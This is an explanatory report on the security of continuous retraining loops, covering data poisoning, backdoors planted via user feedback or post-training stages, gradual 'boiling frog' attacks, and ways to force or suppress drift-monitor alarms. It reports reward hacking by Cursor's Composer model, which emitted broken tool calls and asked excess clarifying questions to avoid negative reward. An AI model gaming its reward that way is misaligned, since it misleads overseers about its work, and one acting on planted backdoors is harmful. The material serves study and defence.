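# Security of continuous training loops: data poisoning, data integrity and the evaluation of retrained models

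## How models are retrained automatically and where an attacker can reach

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. For example, a spam filter can learn from messages that people have marked as spam or legitimate, and use what those messages have in common to sort new ones. Spammers change their wording and honest senders change their habits, so a filter trained only once gets worse over time. Many organisations therefore retrain their models on fresh data, and some have automated the whole process in a retraining loop, which repeatedly collects data and trains, tests and deploys a model with little or no human action.

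Much of the fresh data comes from users, and a few of them may want the model to go wrong. Poisoning means adding or altering training data to change what a model learns. An outsider has to break into something to change an ordinary program, but the operator of a retraining loop accepts outsiders' data by design, and each round gives an attacker another chance. The best-known case is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users taught to post abuse within a day of its launch in 2016.

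### The stages of one cycle

A hypothetical mail provider trains its spam filter on a store of 1,000,000 messages. Every night, it adds 10,000 messages that users labelled during the day and retrains the filter.

1. Collection: the provider keeps copies of the 10,000 messages that users sorted by hand.
2. Labelling: a label is the answer the model should learn to give. Here it comes from a user who pressed "spam" or "not spam". Other operators pay people to label data, or infer labels from what customers do.
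3. Storage: the provider writes the messages and labels to the store, which now holds 1,010,000. A careful operator also keeps a record of where the data came from and what anyone did to it (its provenance), and a hash of each file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes.
4. Retraining trigger: some event starts the new round. The mail provider uses a clock. Other operators wait for enough new data, or for an alarm from a monitor that compares recent data with older data. Such a monitor looks for drift, a change over time in the data a model receives or in the relation between inputs and correct answers.
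5. Training: the provider's machines produce a candidate model, a new filter that nobody has yet approved. The incumbent model, last night's filter, stays in service meanwhile.
6. Acceptance test: the candidate has to pass a set of checks before it replaces the incumbent. Ideally the checks use reference data, meaning trusted examples that the provider keeps out of training.
7. Deployment: the candidate takes over. The provider keeps the old filter in case it needs a rollback, a return to an earlier model or dataset that it believes sound.
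8. New data: the new filter sorts tomorrow's mail, and users label what they see of it.

That eighth stage, which is easy to overlook, makes the process a loop. Few people open their junk folder, so a legitimate message that lands there is seldom corrected. A filter that makes this mistake can therefore leave the next round of training with too few of the labels needed to fix it.

### Training once, in rounds, or after every example

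An attacker can poison a model that is trained once and then frozen, but they get only one opportunity, and the developer can examine the result for as long as they like. *Curie* (Laishram and Phoha, 2016) describes two ways to keep a model current instead, using the example of a system that recognises people by bodily traits such as their walk, which changes over the years. With incremental updating, the system checks its performance on each new example and adjusts the model at once. With periodic retraining, the system collects new examples in a buffer and trains a new model on them after a fixed interval or when performance falls below a threshold.

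The buffer helps security by giving the operator a place to inspect data before the model learns from it. Laishram and Phoha put their poison filter there, between the buffer and the training step. Periodic retraining also produces a separate candidate model to test. A system that updates after every example has no such inspection point or separate candidate unless the operator builds in pauses. The mail filter retrains periodically, as do most of the systems relevant to this report.

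Operators also differ in how much old data they use each time they retrain. This affects the poisoning rate, which is the share of the training data that the attacker controls. Suppose an attacker controls 100 of the night's 10,000 messages. If the provider trains a fresh filter on the whole store of 1,010,000 messages, the poisoning rate is about 0.01%. If it only adjusts the existing filter on the new batch, the same 100 messages give a rate of 1%, about a hundred times higher.

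### A coding model that ships every five hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has published an unusually detailed account of a fast retraining loop. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the initial training of Composer, a model that writes and edits software. This training ends with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat well-rewarded behaviour. Cursor then continues the reinforcement learning on its customers' real work, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explained in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (26 March 2026).

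Software in Cursor's editor turns users' reactions into signals. Each training cycle starts with billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from interactions with the current version. The training system converts these interactions into rewards and uses them to compute a change to all the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Cursor then runs the new version through its test suites, including CursorBench, its own benchmark of real software engineering. If nothing has become significantly worse, Cursor releases the new version. The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release nearly five versions a day.

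Cursor retrains quickly to keep the data "on-policy", which means that the model in training is the same one that produced the data. Older data would make training harder and, according to Jackson and colleagues, raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. A longer acceptance test therefore delays the new model and also lets the data go stale. The reported gains are modest. In a comparison on live users, Composer 1.5's edits stayed in customers' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error and call the training objective noisy.

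They also report two failures of the loop that involved no attacker. Both were reward hacking, where a model earns reward in a way its designers did not intend.

Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first cleaned the training data by discarding any example with an invalid tool call. This taught Composer to emit broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward. Suppose success earns +1 and failure −1, and the model has a 20% chance of success. A real attempt then earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a broken call earns zero. Cursor fixed the fault by counting broken calls as failures.

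In the other, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so code it never wrote could not lower its reward. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Some such questions are welcome, but nothing in the reward function discouraged asking too many, and the rate of editing would have dropped steeply if Cursor had not intervened. Cursor changed the reward after its monitoring showed the trend. Jackson and colleagues credit this monitoring, rather than the tests that each version had to pass before release, with catching the problem.

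They argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulated benchmark, because people who want their work done will notice, and each exploit then serves as a bug report. That seems right for accidents. As they say, it depends on a reward that captures what users want. It also assumes that the users are sincere, and their post does not discuss hostile ones.

### Poisoning a model and fooling it

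An attacker can also defeat a model without changing it through training. A spammer can study the filter and write a message that gets past it, perhaps by putting the text inside an image. Security researchers call this evasion. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Machine learning principles* defines evasion as giving a system a specific input designed to make it fail, and poisoning as putting malicious data into the training process. It classes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read, as evasion.

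An attacker who evades a filter gets one message or template through until the provider closes the gap. Poisoning the filter makes it misclassify messages for every user, and the poisoned data stays in the training store, where the next filter can learn from it too. But the poisoner has to wait for the next round of training and usually has to guess how the filter works. For that reason, Laishram and Phoha expect a real attacker to probe the model first, although their own experiments give the attacker full knowledge of it.

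An attacker may poison the training data to make the mail filter worse in general, to make it misclassify mail from one particular sender, or to plant a backdoor. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a pattern the attacker chose, called the cue. If the cue were an odd phrase in the footer, the filter would pass any mail containing that phrase and work normally on all other mail.

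In a training loop, an attack that evades the model can also poison its training data. Suppose the provider also began to label every unreported message as legitimate. Spam that got past tonight's filter and that nobody reported would then enter the store with the wrong label.

### Degrees of access

An attacker's options depend on which stages of the cycle they can reach. Ordinary users have the least access, since they can only send mail and press the two buttons. But an attacker with 100 accounts that each label ten messages a day still supplies 1,000 of the 10,000 new examples in the batch, or about 0.1% of the store. ETSI's European standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) requires developers who offer a model to outside customers through an API to guard against attacks by that route, and suggests rate limits to prevent rapid poisoning. Rate limits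 are less effective against an attacker who poisons the model slowly.

A labeller can mislabel messages that other people wrote. The messages are genuine, so checking their text alone reveals nothing unusual. Users of the mail filter label only their own mail, but if the provider pays staff to settle disputed reports, those staff can influence the labels on anyone's mail.

Data suppliers deliver many examples at once. If the provider buys a file of 50,000 spam samples from a security firm, whoever can alter that file can affect as many training examples as users label in five nights. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), in guidance released with the NCSC and six other agencies, lists training data as one part of a supply chain in which any component may carry risks. For large language models, the supplier may be the open internet, and the NCSC has warned that attackers can tamper with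 what developers scrape from it. Ready-made models are also part of the supply chain. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes that Composer 2 and its successor, Composer 2.5, both build on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

An insider with write access to the store can bypass collection and relabel messages from years ago or edit the training code, and perhaps the provenance records. An AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out tasks by running commands, can do the same if the operator has given it write access to help maintain the system. An outsider who can plant instructions where the agent will read them may then be able to use that access. ETSI requires separate environments for development and tuning, under the principle of least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access its task needs.

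Whoever controls the acceptance test has the most powerful position, because every other attack has to get past it. Without touching the training data, they can approve a candidate model that someone else has poisoned, or reject good candidates so that the current model stays in use and becomes outdated. The provider can also give users some of this control by accident. If it draws its test messages from the nightly batch, an attacker who writes a tenth of the batch also writes about a tenth of the test. These risks are the reason to run the test in a trusted evaluation environment, whose data, code and results the retraining loop cannot alter. Such an environment can supply an attestation, a signed statement, often produced by hardware, of which code and data a machine loaded.

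### The NCSC's rule for retrained models

The NCSC calls all this continual learning and says that, from a security point of view, the term covers "any time that your model's behaviour is affected by data collected during operation". That includes the nightly mail filter and a model that a team retrains by hand twice a year on customer logs. Read literally, it also includes an assistant that saves notes about its users and consults them later, though its weights never change. The same document's glossary defines the term more narrowly, as adjusting or continuing to train a deployed model.

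In its guidance, the NCSC acknowledges that continual learning has security benefits. Operators can respond to drift and correct wrong predictions quickly, and attackers face a model that keeps changing, so a spammer who has learned to evade a filter has to check after each update that the method still works. But the NCSC also describes a new route of attack, in which possibly untrusted people change the model's logic. Frequent updates protect mainly against evasion, because poisoners can use the updates themselves to attack the model.

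The NCSC's central rule is that operators should treat a retrained model as a new model. Even without an attacker, retraining moves the boundary between one answer and another, so a model can get things wrong that it used to get right. The results may differ most at the edges of what the old model did well. The NCSC therefore says that updates may need tests as rigorous as those before the original release. It also advises operators to track every change to the data and the model, to call in a human when a metric moves too far from its earlier value, and to be able to roll back to an earlier version.

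The NCSC published the first edition of *Principles for the security of machine learning* in 2022. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance* reported at the time that security would need to be reviewed again for each new model version, possibly several times a day. The current edition keeps this rule. According to DataGuidance, it dates from 22 May 2024 and adds material on large language models and supply chains. Both editions exclude reinforcement learning on the ground that its development works differently, and provide at most a foundation for it. Cursor's loop uses reinforcement learning, so it falls outside the scope of the guidance even though it runs at the pace anticipated in the first edition.

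The ETSI standard is newer, published in December 2025. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces it back to guidelines that the NCSC wrote with its American counterpart. Under the standard, developers and operators "shall" repeat their data checks whenever they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. The rules on testing are looser. All released models need a security assessment, but developers only "should" treat a "major" update as a new version and repeat the security tests, and the standard does not define "major". A developer working at Cursor's pace would make almost 300 updates in two months, and could call every one of them minor even if the resulting model behaved quite differently from the one that passed the last full assessment.

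## Poisoning spread over many rounds of retraining

Many small updates can add up to a large change, and an attacker can cause this deliberately. If each night's poisoned data changes the mail filter only slightly, the provider may compare each new candidate with the previous night's filter, find almost no difference and approve it. How far the attacker can shift the filter depends heavily on whether clean data counteracts the poison.

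### What the attacker may want

A model that keeps learning is open to forced forgetting, as well as to the general damage, narrow errors and backdoors that an attacker can also cause in a model trained only once. A neural network that trains on new data tends to forget some of what it learned from old data, and an attacker can make this forgetting worse. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, trained a small image-recognition network on five tasks in a row, each with two kinds of object. They poisoned only the third task, by applying one distortion, such as blur, to every training image of one of its two kinds. The network could then tell the two kinds apart by the distortion, without learning as much about what the objects looked like. At the end of the sequence, its accuracy was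 43.8% on the two earlier tasks, against 62.3% without the attack, and 50.2% on the two later tasks, against 63.9%. When they trained a network on all five tasks together, the same poison did no harm to the other four.

This attack needs a lot of access to the training data. In a larger version of the experiment, distorting 80% of the images in the affected classes did much less harm than distorting all of them. A company that supplies a whole batch of data could distort every image in those classes, but an ordinary user could not. Mixing some old examples into later training also weakened the attack. A mail provider that retrains its filter on all its stored data therefore has some protection against forced forgetting, unlike one that updates its filter on each night's batch.

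### What repetition adds

Repeated retraining lets an attacker add poisoned data gradually. Someone who wants 3,000 mislabelled messages in the store can submit ten a night for 300 nights, which is slow enough to stay within a rate limit.

Spreading the poisoning over many rounds also gives the attacker feedback. After each release, they can send a test message to their own account and see how the filter classifies it. If the filter has shifted in the direction they want, they continue; otherwise, they try something else.

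The effects can also persist, because poisoned messages stay in the store and a poisoned filter affects which mail users see and correct the next day.

But every round also brings in honest data, which may undo the attacker's work. In one simple case, we can calculate how much the honest data counteracts the poisoning.

### Dragging a running mean

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies a detector that learns what normal network traffic looks like. The detector represents each request as a point in space and keeps a running mean of the points it has accepted. If a new point lies within a distance r of the mean, the detector accepts it and updates the mean. Otherwise, it raises an alarm.

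Suppose a detector accepts requests within a distance r of the mean, and an attacker wants to send a malicious request that lies 4r from the mean. The detector would reject it today, so the attacker first sends harmless requests that lie in the same direction. Each is placed right at the edge of the region accepted at the time, so the detector treats it as normal. If the detector has a fixed memory of 1,000 points, each new point counts for one thousandth of the mean and moves it by r/1,000. The edge moves too, so the attacker can place the next point slightly further out. After 3,000 points the mean has moved by 3r. The malicious request now lies exactly r from the mean, and the detector accepts it.

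The attack is much harder if the detector keeps every point it accepts. It starts with 1,000 points, so the attacker's k-th point moves the mean by only about r/(1,000 + k). After k points, the mean has moved by roughly r × ln(1 + k/1,000). A shift of 3r therefore takes 1,000 × (e³ − 1), or about 19,000, points. The first r of movement takes about 1,700 points, the second about 4,700 and the third about 12,700.

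With unlimited memory, legitimate changes in the data also move the mean more and more slowly, so an operator who retrains because the world changes cannot keep every point at full weight indefinitely. A larger fixed memory is a compromise. With 10,000 points in memory, shifting the mean by 3r takes 30,000 points instead of 3,000.

Kloft and Laskov also worked out what happens when the attacker supplies only a share v of the traffic, rather than all of it as assumed so far. The attacker's points push the mean forward by an average of v × r/n per arrival, where n is the size of the memory. Honest points still cluster around the original mean, so they pull the current mean back by an average of (1 − v) × D/n per arrival, where D is the distance it has moved. The two effects balance when D = r × v/(1 − v), and on average the mean never moves further than that.

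An attacker with 5% of the traffic can therefore move the mean by at most about 0.05r, however long they continue. With half the traffic they can move it by r, and they need at least 75% to move it by 3r. In a simulation with a 5% share and a memory of 100,000 points, the mean stayed close to the predicted curve over 500,000 arrivals.

This result assumes that the detector always accepts honest points, an assumption Kloft and Laskov themselves call artificial. In practice, once the mean has moved, some honest points fall outside the radius, so the detector rejects them and they no longer pull the mean back. If the mean shifted by more than 2r, the detector would reject every honest point, leaving none to counteract the attack.

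Kloft and Laskov therefore dropped the assumption and added a safeguard. The operator watches the rate of false alarms and, if it passes a set limit, restores a safe earlier state and pauses the learning. With a limit of 2.5% and an attacker who has 5% of the traffic, the cap on the average shift is about 0.08r, not much worse than before. The protection depends on both honest data and an operator who notices when the detector starts to reject it.

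They also tried the attack on real web requests, using a detector with a memory of 250 points and an attacker in full control of the new data. The mean moved in proportion to the number of poisoned requests, but at about half the speed that the simple formula gives, probably partly because it is hard to build a valid web request at exactly the right point in feature space.

### The boiling frog

Most retraining loops do not update after every example, so the attacker has to work in rounds. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) studied a detector for floods of traffic on Abilene, an American backbone network with 12 main nodes. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns behind most of the variation in the data, and raised an alarm when traffic did not fit them.

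An attacker who plans to flood a route can first send junk traffic along it in uneven bursts. The detector then learns that large swings on that route are normal. When trained on clean data, the detector missed about 4% of floods. One week of junk that raised traffic on the affected links by 10% increased the miss rate to 24%.

The researchers then let the attacker spread the poisoning over several weekly retrainings. They called this a boiling-frog strategy, after the story that a frog will stay in water that heats up slowly enough. With traffic rising by 5% a week, the attacker had a 50% chance of evading the detector after three weeks. To get the same chance in a single week, the attacker would have needed a rise of about 18%. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009), by the same group, describes this as a trade-off between the duration of the poisoning and the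 volume of junk traffic.

In these experiments, the current detector screened each week's data before retraining and discarded whatever looked abnormal. At the slower rates of increase, this removed only about 5% of the junk. When the attacker raised traffic by 15% a week, the screening caught more at first, but within about a month it was doing no better than at the slower rates. The detector had been trained on poisoned data, so each successful round of poisoning made the next round's junk harder to detect.

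The multi-week results come from simulated traffic with no long-term trend. The researchers used simulated traffic because real traffic changed so much from week to week that the detector often performed badly even with no attacker. They argue that real conditions would be harder for the defender because genuine drift would help conceal the poison. That seems likely, although erratic traffic could also disrupt a carefully planned schedule. In *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), they also tested the attacks against a more robust detector, which withstood the slow schedules for much longer.

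### Poisoning by upvote and downvote

Many chatbots let users rate answers, and some developers train on the ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested what an attacker can do by only writing prompts and rating the answers. The attacker cannot write the model's answers, but can word a prompt so that the model sometimes gives a false statement and sometimes a true one, then upvote the false ones and downvote the rest.

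The researchers trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated answers. The attacker supplied 200 of them (10%), and the rest came from a public set of ordinary feedback. Some of the attacker's examples were about an invented animal. After training, the researchers asked the model to choose between a true and a false statement about the animal, using none of the attacker's wording. It chose the false one 51% of the time, up from 5% before the attack, and 65% of the time in a stronger version of the attack. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge and reasoning, stayed at around 60%. The test has no questions about invented animals, so an operator who relied on it would not have noticed the attack.

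It is easier to influence a model's choice between two given statements than the answers it writes itself. When the researchers asked open questions about the invented animal or about false financial news, the attack had no effect at training sizes of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, even with 40% of them poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the model gave false answers 16% of the time. For insecure programming, however, the standard 200 examples were enough to make the model write code with a chosen security flaw in 60% of open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to encourage something a model already does occasionally than to overturn what it knows.

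The training method also seems to matter. The main results used KTO, which learns from single votes. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the false choice appeared in 11% of multiple-choice trials and 5% of open answers. The paper calls these effects comparable to the main results, but they look much weaker. Each experiment also covered only one round of training, so the study doesn't show how much an attacker would gain by repeating the attack.

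Hillel and colleagues tested a common assumption among developers, that user feedback is fairly safe because one person's malicious votes are far outnumbered by everyone else's. When they mixed 100 poisoned examples about financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without the poison. They suspect that ordinary feedback does little to cancel the attack because most of it is about other things.

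### A count or a share

If ordinary data does not counteract poisoned data, the poisoning rate may be the wrong thing to measure. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain cue.

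The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but did not take hold with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the backdoor's success had depended on this share, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents to match the smallest. For the two smaller sizes, the backdoor also worked about equally well when the amount of clean text was halved or doubled and the poison stayed fixed.

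Other experiments gave similar results. The researchers took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a cue, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, almost regardless of the rate. They also fine-tuned a finished model, Llama 3.1 8B, to obey harmful requests that came with a cue. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

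This seems to contradict the running-mean result, where the outcome depends on the attacker's share. The results probably differ because honest traffic in Kloft and Laskov's model directly counteracts the attacker's, while clean text does not contain the cue and so does not teach the model to behave normally when the cue appears. The attacker's share should still matter for general damage, because those attacks have to compete with honest examples of the same kind.

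The difference matters for a retraining loop that keeps its data. Suppose an attacker adds ten backdoored messages to the mail provider's store each night. After 25 nights, the store holds 250 of them among 1,250,000 messages, a poisoning rate of only 0.02%, but the count has reached the number that Souly and colleagues found sufficient. The growing store would therefore offer less protection than its size suggests. Their figure comes from language models and a simple backdoor, so the number for a spam filter could be much higher or lower.

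Souly and colleagues note that their backdoors were narrow and that more complicated behaviour might need more poisoned examples. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They did not show that a backdoor planted early would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant.

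### Poisoning successive stages of training

That later training usually has several stages, often with data from different suppliers. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates good answers. In preference training, it learns which of two answers people prefer. DPO trains the model on these preferences directly, while PPO, a form of reinforcement learning, uses a separate reward model to score the model's answers. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that poison more than one of these stages. Their backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests whenever a certain phrase appeared. They tested four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

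When the attacker poisoned only the fine-tuning data, the backdoor worked well at first, but clean preference training brought its success rate down to almost zero. When the attacker poisoned 0.5% of the relevant fine-tuning examples and 1% of the preference pairs, the backdoor worked every time after DPO. With 1.5% of the preference pairs poisoned and clean fine-tuning data, it worked 92.8% of the time.

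Sanderson and colleagues describe this as splitting a fixed budget, but the comparison is loose because it adds percentages of two datasets of different sizes. The 0.5% refers to the 4,500 examples that teach the model to refuse harmful requests, so it amounts to about 22 examples. Success also depends on how the poison is split. With 2% in fine-tuning and 0.5% in preference training, the total was larger but the success rate was only 60.8%.

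With PPO, poisoning only the fine-tuning data failed, and so did poisoning only the reward model's data, even at 5%. Poisoning both produced a working backdoor in the larger models but not in the smallest one. A security team that tested each supplier's data separately could have concluded that neither dataset was dangerous.

In the same study, a clean DPO stage between the poisoned fine-tuning and the poisoned PPO stage largely suppressed the early backdoor, and the later poison could not restore it. Two attackers who used different phrases without coordinating did not get the same benefit, and the later one mostly prevailed. Sanderson and colleagues add that some reinforcement learning uses automatic checks, such as whether an answer to a mathematics problem is correct, and so has no outside preference labels to poison. Cursor's loop lacks that protection because its rewards come partly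 from users' reactions.

These experiments ran each stage once, whereas a retraining loop repeats the same stage many times. Poison from one round could plausibly likewise lie dormant until a later round strengthens it, but the study did not test that.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Tay is weaker evidence of poisoning through retraining than its fame suggests. Microsoft put the chatbot on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within a day. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice-president, wrote shortly afterwards that a coordinated attack by a group of people had exploited a vulnerability in it. But some of the worst messages came from users telling Tay to repeat what they wrote, which requires no learning. Microsoft did not publish how much of the abuse came from training and how much from repetition. The case shows how quickly hostile users can organise when a system responds to them in public.

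Gmail is closer to the hypothetical mail provider. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in 2018 that the company had seen at least four large-scale attempts to skew its spam filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. Groups of spammers reported huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate, hoping the filter would learn to let similar ones through. This is good evidence that attackers with a financial motive consider poisoning worth trying, but Bursztein described only attempts, so it doesn't show that they succeeded.

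By 2026 some people were poisoning data in protest. Poison Fountain, a project that became public that January, asked website owners to serve corrupted material, including code with subtle mistakes, to the programs that collect training data for AI companies. Its organisers wanted to damage the models and cited the finding that a small number of documents can poison one. They can count how often these programs download the pages, but a download does not show that a developer kept the page after filtering, trained on it, or ended up with a worse model. The 250 documents in the experiment all taught one response to one cue. Clean data should offer more resistance to a large collection of varied mistakes meant to cause general damage.

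False answers from AI search tools don't prove that such campaigns work, because these tools read web pages when someone asks a question and can repeat a lie posted an hour earlier even though the model has not changed. In that case, deleting the page or switching off search should remove the false answer. To show that poison has changed a model, a researcher would have to find the effect with search switched off, and preferably compare the model with one trained without the suspect pages. Few outsiders can do that with a commercial model.

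### How practical is it?

Poisoning had little effect in some experiments. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SpamDam*, collected more than 76,000 spam text messages that people had posted on social networks and trained filters on them. They considered poisoning rates below 5% realistic. At those rates, poisoning meant to cause general damage reduced the share of spam caught by at most 1.6 percentage points and hardly changed the number of legitimate messages blocked. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, studied neural networks that detect attacks on industrial control systems and keep learning in use. These seemed harder to poison than models in other fields, so the boiling-frog results do not carry over to every detector that retrains.

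The argument from dilution also holds when thousands of users label the same kind of message, because a few dishonest users will not change what the filter learns about it. The formula for the running mean makes this precise. To control a large share of the data, an attacker has to create and maintain many accounts, which costs money and may attract attention.

However, in the same study of text messages, Li and colleagues also designed a backdoor that makes a filter block legitimate messages. The attacker reports spam that contains a certain pattern, perhaps one typical of a well-known organisation, until the filter treats the pattern as a sign of spam. Poisoning 1% of the spam messages made the filter block the targeted messages 54% of the time, while its overall accuracy fell by only 1.58%. A 2026 paper likewise found that classifiers that screen for misuse of AI systems were vulnerable,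 when retrained, at a poisoning rate of 1%.

Much of the disagreement therefore comes from measuring different attacks. At realistic poisoning rates, an attacker who tries to ruin a filter for everyone will probably fail, and the operator would notice if they succeeded. Getting the filter to block one sender, or making it respond to one cue, takes far less data and may barely change overall accuracy.

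## Drift monitors as retraining triggers

Poison that barely changes a filter's accuracy may also barely change the statistics of the incoming data, so a drift monitor may miss it. An operator can save money by retraining only when the monitor raises an alarm, but this gives attackers another target. Anyone who can cause or prevent alarms can influence when the model is retrained and on which data.

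### What can change

In December the mail filter receives more receipts and delivery notices, but these are still legitimate mail. This is input drift, which Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, call virtual drift. It changes only p(x), the probability of receiving message x. They use the term real drift for a change in p(y|x), the probability that message x has label y. This happens, for example, when users tire of a shop's daily offers and begin to regard them as spam.

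Either kind of drift can raise the model's measured error rate, and so can bad labels. If a group of users starts pressing the wrong button, the filter's measured error rate rises even though neither the filter nor the mail has changed.

Input drift is often harmless. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) examined 590,000 payment transactions from a dataset used in fraud detection research. Between the earlier and later halves of the data, 190 of the 428 features had shifted significantly, yet fraud detection did not get consistently worse. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) notes that monitoring inputs raises false alarms over harmless changes, while monitoring the model's quality requires correct labels, which take time and money to get. The mail provider gets its labels free from its users, but some of those users might be attacking it.

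Noise, such as a user's slip of the finger, is error without a purpose or consistent direction, so much of it averages out over a large window. An attacker, however, chooses messages for their effect. Sethi and Kantardzic studied attackers who evade a model and found that the drift they cause is distinctive because it affects only the malicious class and depends on the weaknesses of the model in service. A sudden change in spam exactly where the current filter is weak would fit that description. Drift caused by poisoning need not fit it, because a poisoner can also send harmless messages and mislabel them.

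A drift alarm gives little evidence of whether someone changed the data deliberately. *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of poisoning in networks of connected devices, found no clear overlap between its drift alarms and the examples whose labels the researchers had flipped, and it warns against treating an alarm as proof of poisoning.

### Comparing two windows

Most drift monitors compare two windows of data, one older and one newer. Suppose the mail provider compares yesterday's 10,000 messages with today's, using message length. Yesterday 62% of the messages had at most 200 words, and today 59% do, so the gap at 200 words is 0.03. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, D, is the largest such gap at any length:

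D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

Here F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the shares of messages with at most x words in the first and second windows. D is 0 if the two windows have identical distributions and 1 if every message in one window is longer than every message in the other.

Two random samples from the same source also differ a little. For large windows of n and m messages, the usual 5% threshold is about 1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm)). If nothing has changed, D exceeds this threshold in about one comparison in twenty. With 10,000 messages in each window, the threshold is 1.36 × √(20,000/100,000,000), or about 0.019, so a D of 0.03 raises an alarm.

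Suppose that honest mail has not changed, but an attacker wrote 100 of today's messages, or 1%. Even if all 100 are longer than any honest message, they move the curve by at most 0.01 at any point. Chance alone typically produces a D of about 0.012, so with the attack D will often still be below 0.019, and the monitor may miss it. With 200 such messages, D is at least 0.02 and an alarm is certain. Messages that stand out less have a smaller effect, so in practice an attacker might need to write a few per cent of the window to set off the alarm.

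The ten backdoored messages a night in the earlier example could move D by at most 0.001, so this kind of monitor has almost no chance of detecting them.

The threshold also depends on window size. With 1,000 messages in each window it rises to about 0.061, so a much larger share of poison could go undetected. With 100,000 it falls to about 0.006, and the monitor reacts to small changes that may not matter. Testing more features makes false alarms more likely. If the provider tests 20 independent features every night at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm on any given night. Testing each feature at the 0.25% level corrects for this but raises the threshold to about 0.026, so the attacker could again add more poison without being detected.

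### Forcing an alarm and preventing one

Many drift detectors give two signals, as Korycki and Krawczyk explain. After a warning, the system starts saving recent examples in a buffer. After a full alarm, it replaces the old model with one trained on that buffer. An attacker who causes the warning can therefore also supply some of the data for the new model. If the 200 long messages carried false labels, they could both start the retraining and poison it.

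A false alarm wastes computing time on retraining even if the poison has no effect. It can also waste money, because some operators pay experts to label the examples that look new. Korycki and Krawczyk point out that fake drift uses up this labelling budget even when the experts recognise it as fake. In malware filtering, the monitor's output may also determine what the next model is trained on. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) describes systems that add the most drifted files to the training set.

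Other attackers want to prevent retraining because the old filter lets their mail through. Suppose that on the day the share of short messages fell from 62% to 59%, this was the largest gap at any length. If an attacker supplies 300 of the day's messages and makes them all short, the share rises to 0.97 × 59% + 3%, or about 60.2%. The gap shrinks to 0.018, just below the threshold, so the provider keeps the old filter.

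An attacker can also use up the operator's limited number of retrainings. Dasari simulated operators who could retrain only 5, 10 or 20 times over a stream of 10,000 examples, with a lasting change halfway through in some runs. One trigger started a retraining whenever the recent error rate passed a fixed limit. When the model stayed frozen between retrainings, noise caused this trigger to use 66–77% of its retrainings before the change. In the runs with the shortest training delay, it had none left when the change came. On the fraud data, a more cautious statistical detector called ADWIN used all its retrainings on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial settings.

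These simulations had no attacker, but someone who caused false alarms on purpose should be able to achieve the same result. An attacker could also postpone the response to a real change by forcing a retraining just before it, because Dasari's simulated system could not start a retraining while another was in progress.

### Changes that a windowed detector misses

A drift detector that compares two windows of data can miss a large change even when it has plenty of data. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) identifies exactly which changes it misses. The theorem assumes unlimited data, which removes sampling error, and a distance measure that is zero only for identical distributions. Under these assumptions, the detector misses a change if and only if the average distribution in one window equals the average in the other for every pair of windows it compares.

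What this means depends on how the operator chooses the windows:

- With two adjacent windows of equal length that slide along the stream, the detector misses exactly those changes that repeat with a period of one window length.
- With a fixed reference window, it misses changes that repeat in this way after the reference period, provided that their average matches the reference.
- With a reference window that keeps growing, it misses only changes within the initial period, and only if the data then stays constant at the average of that period.

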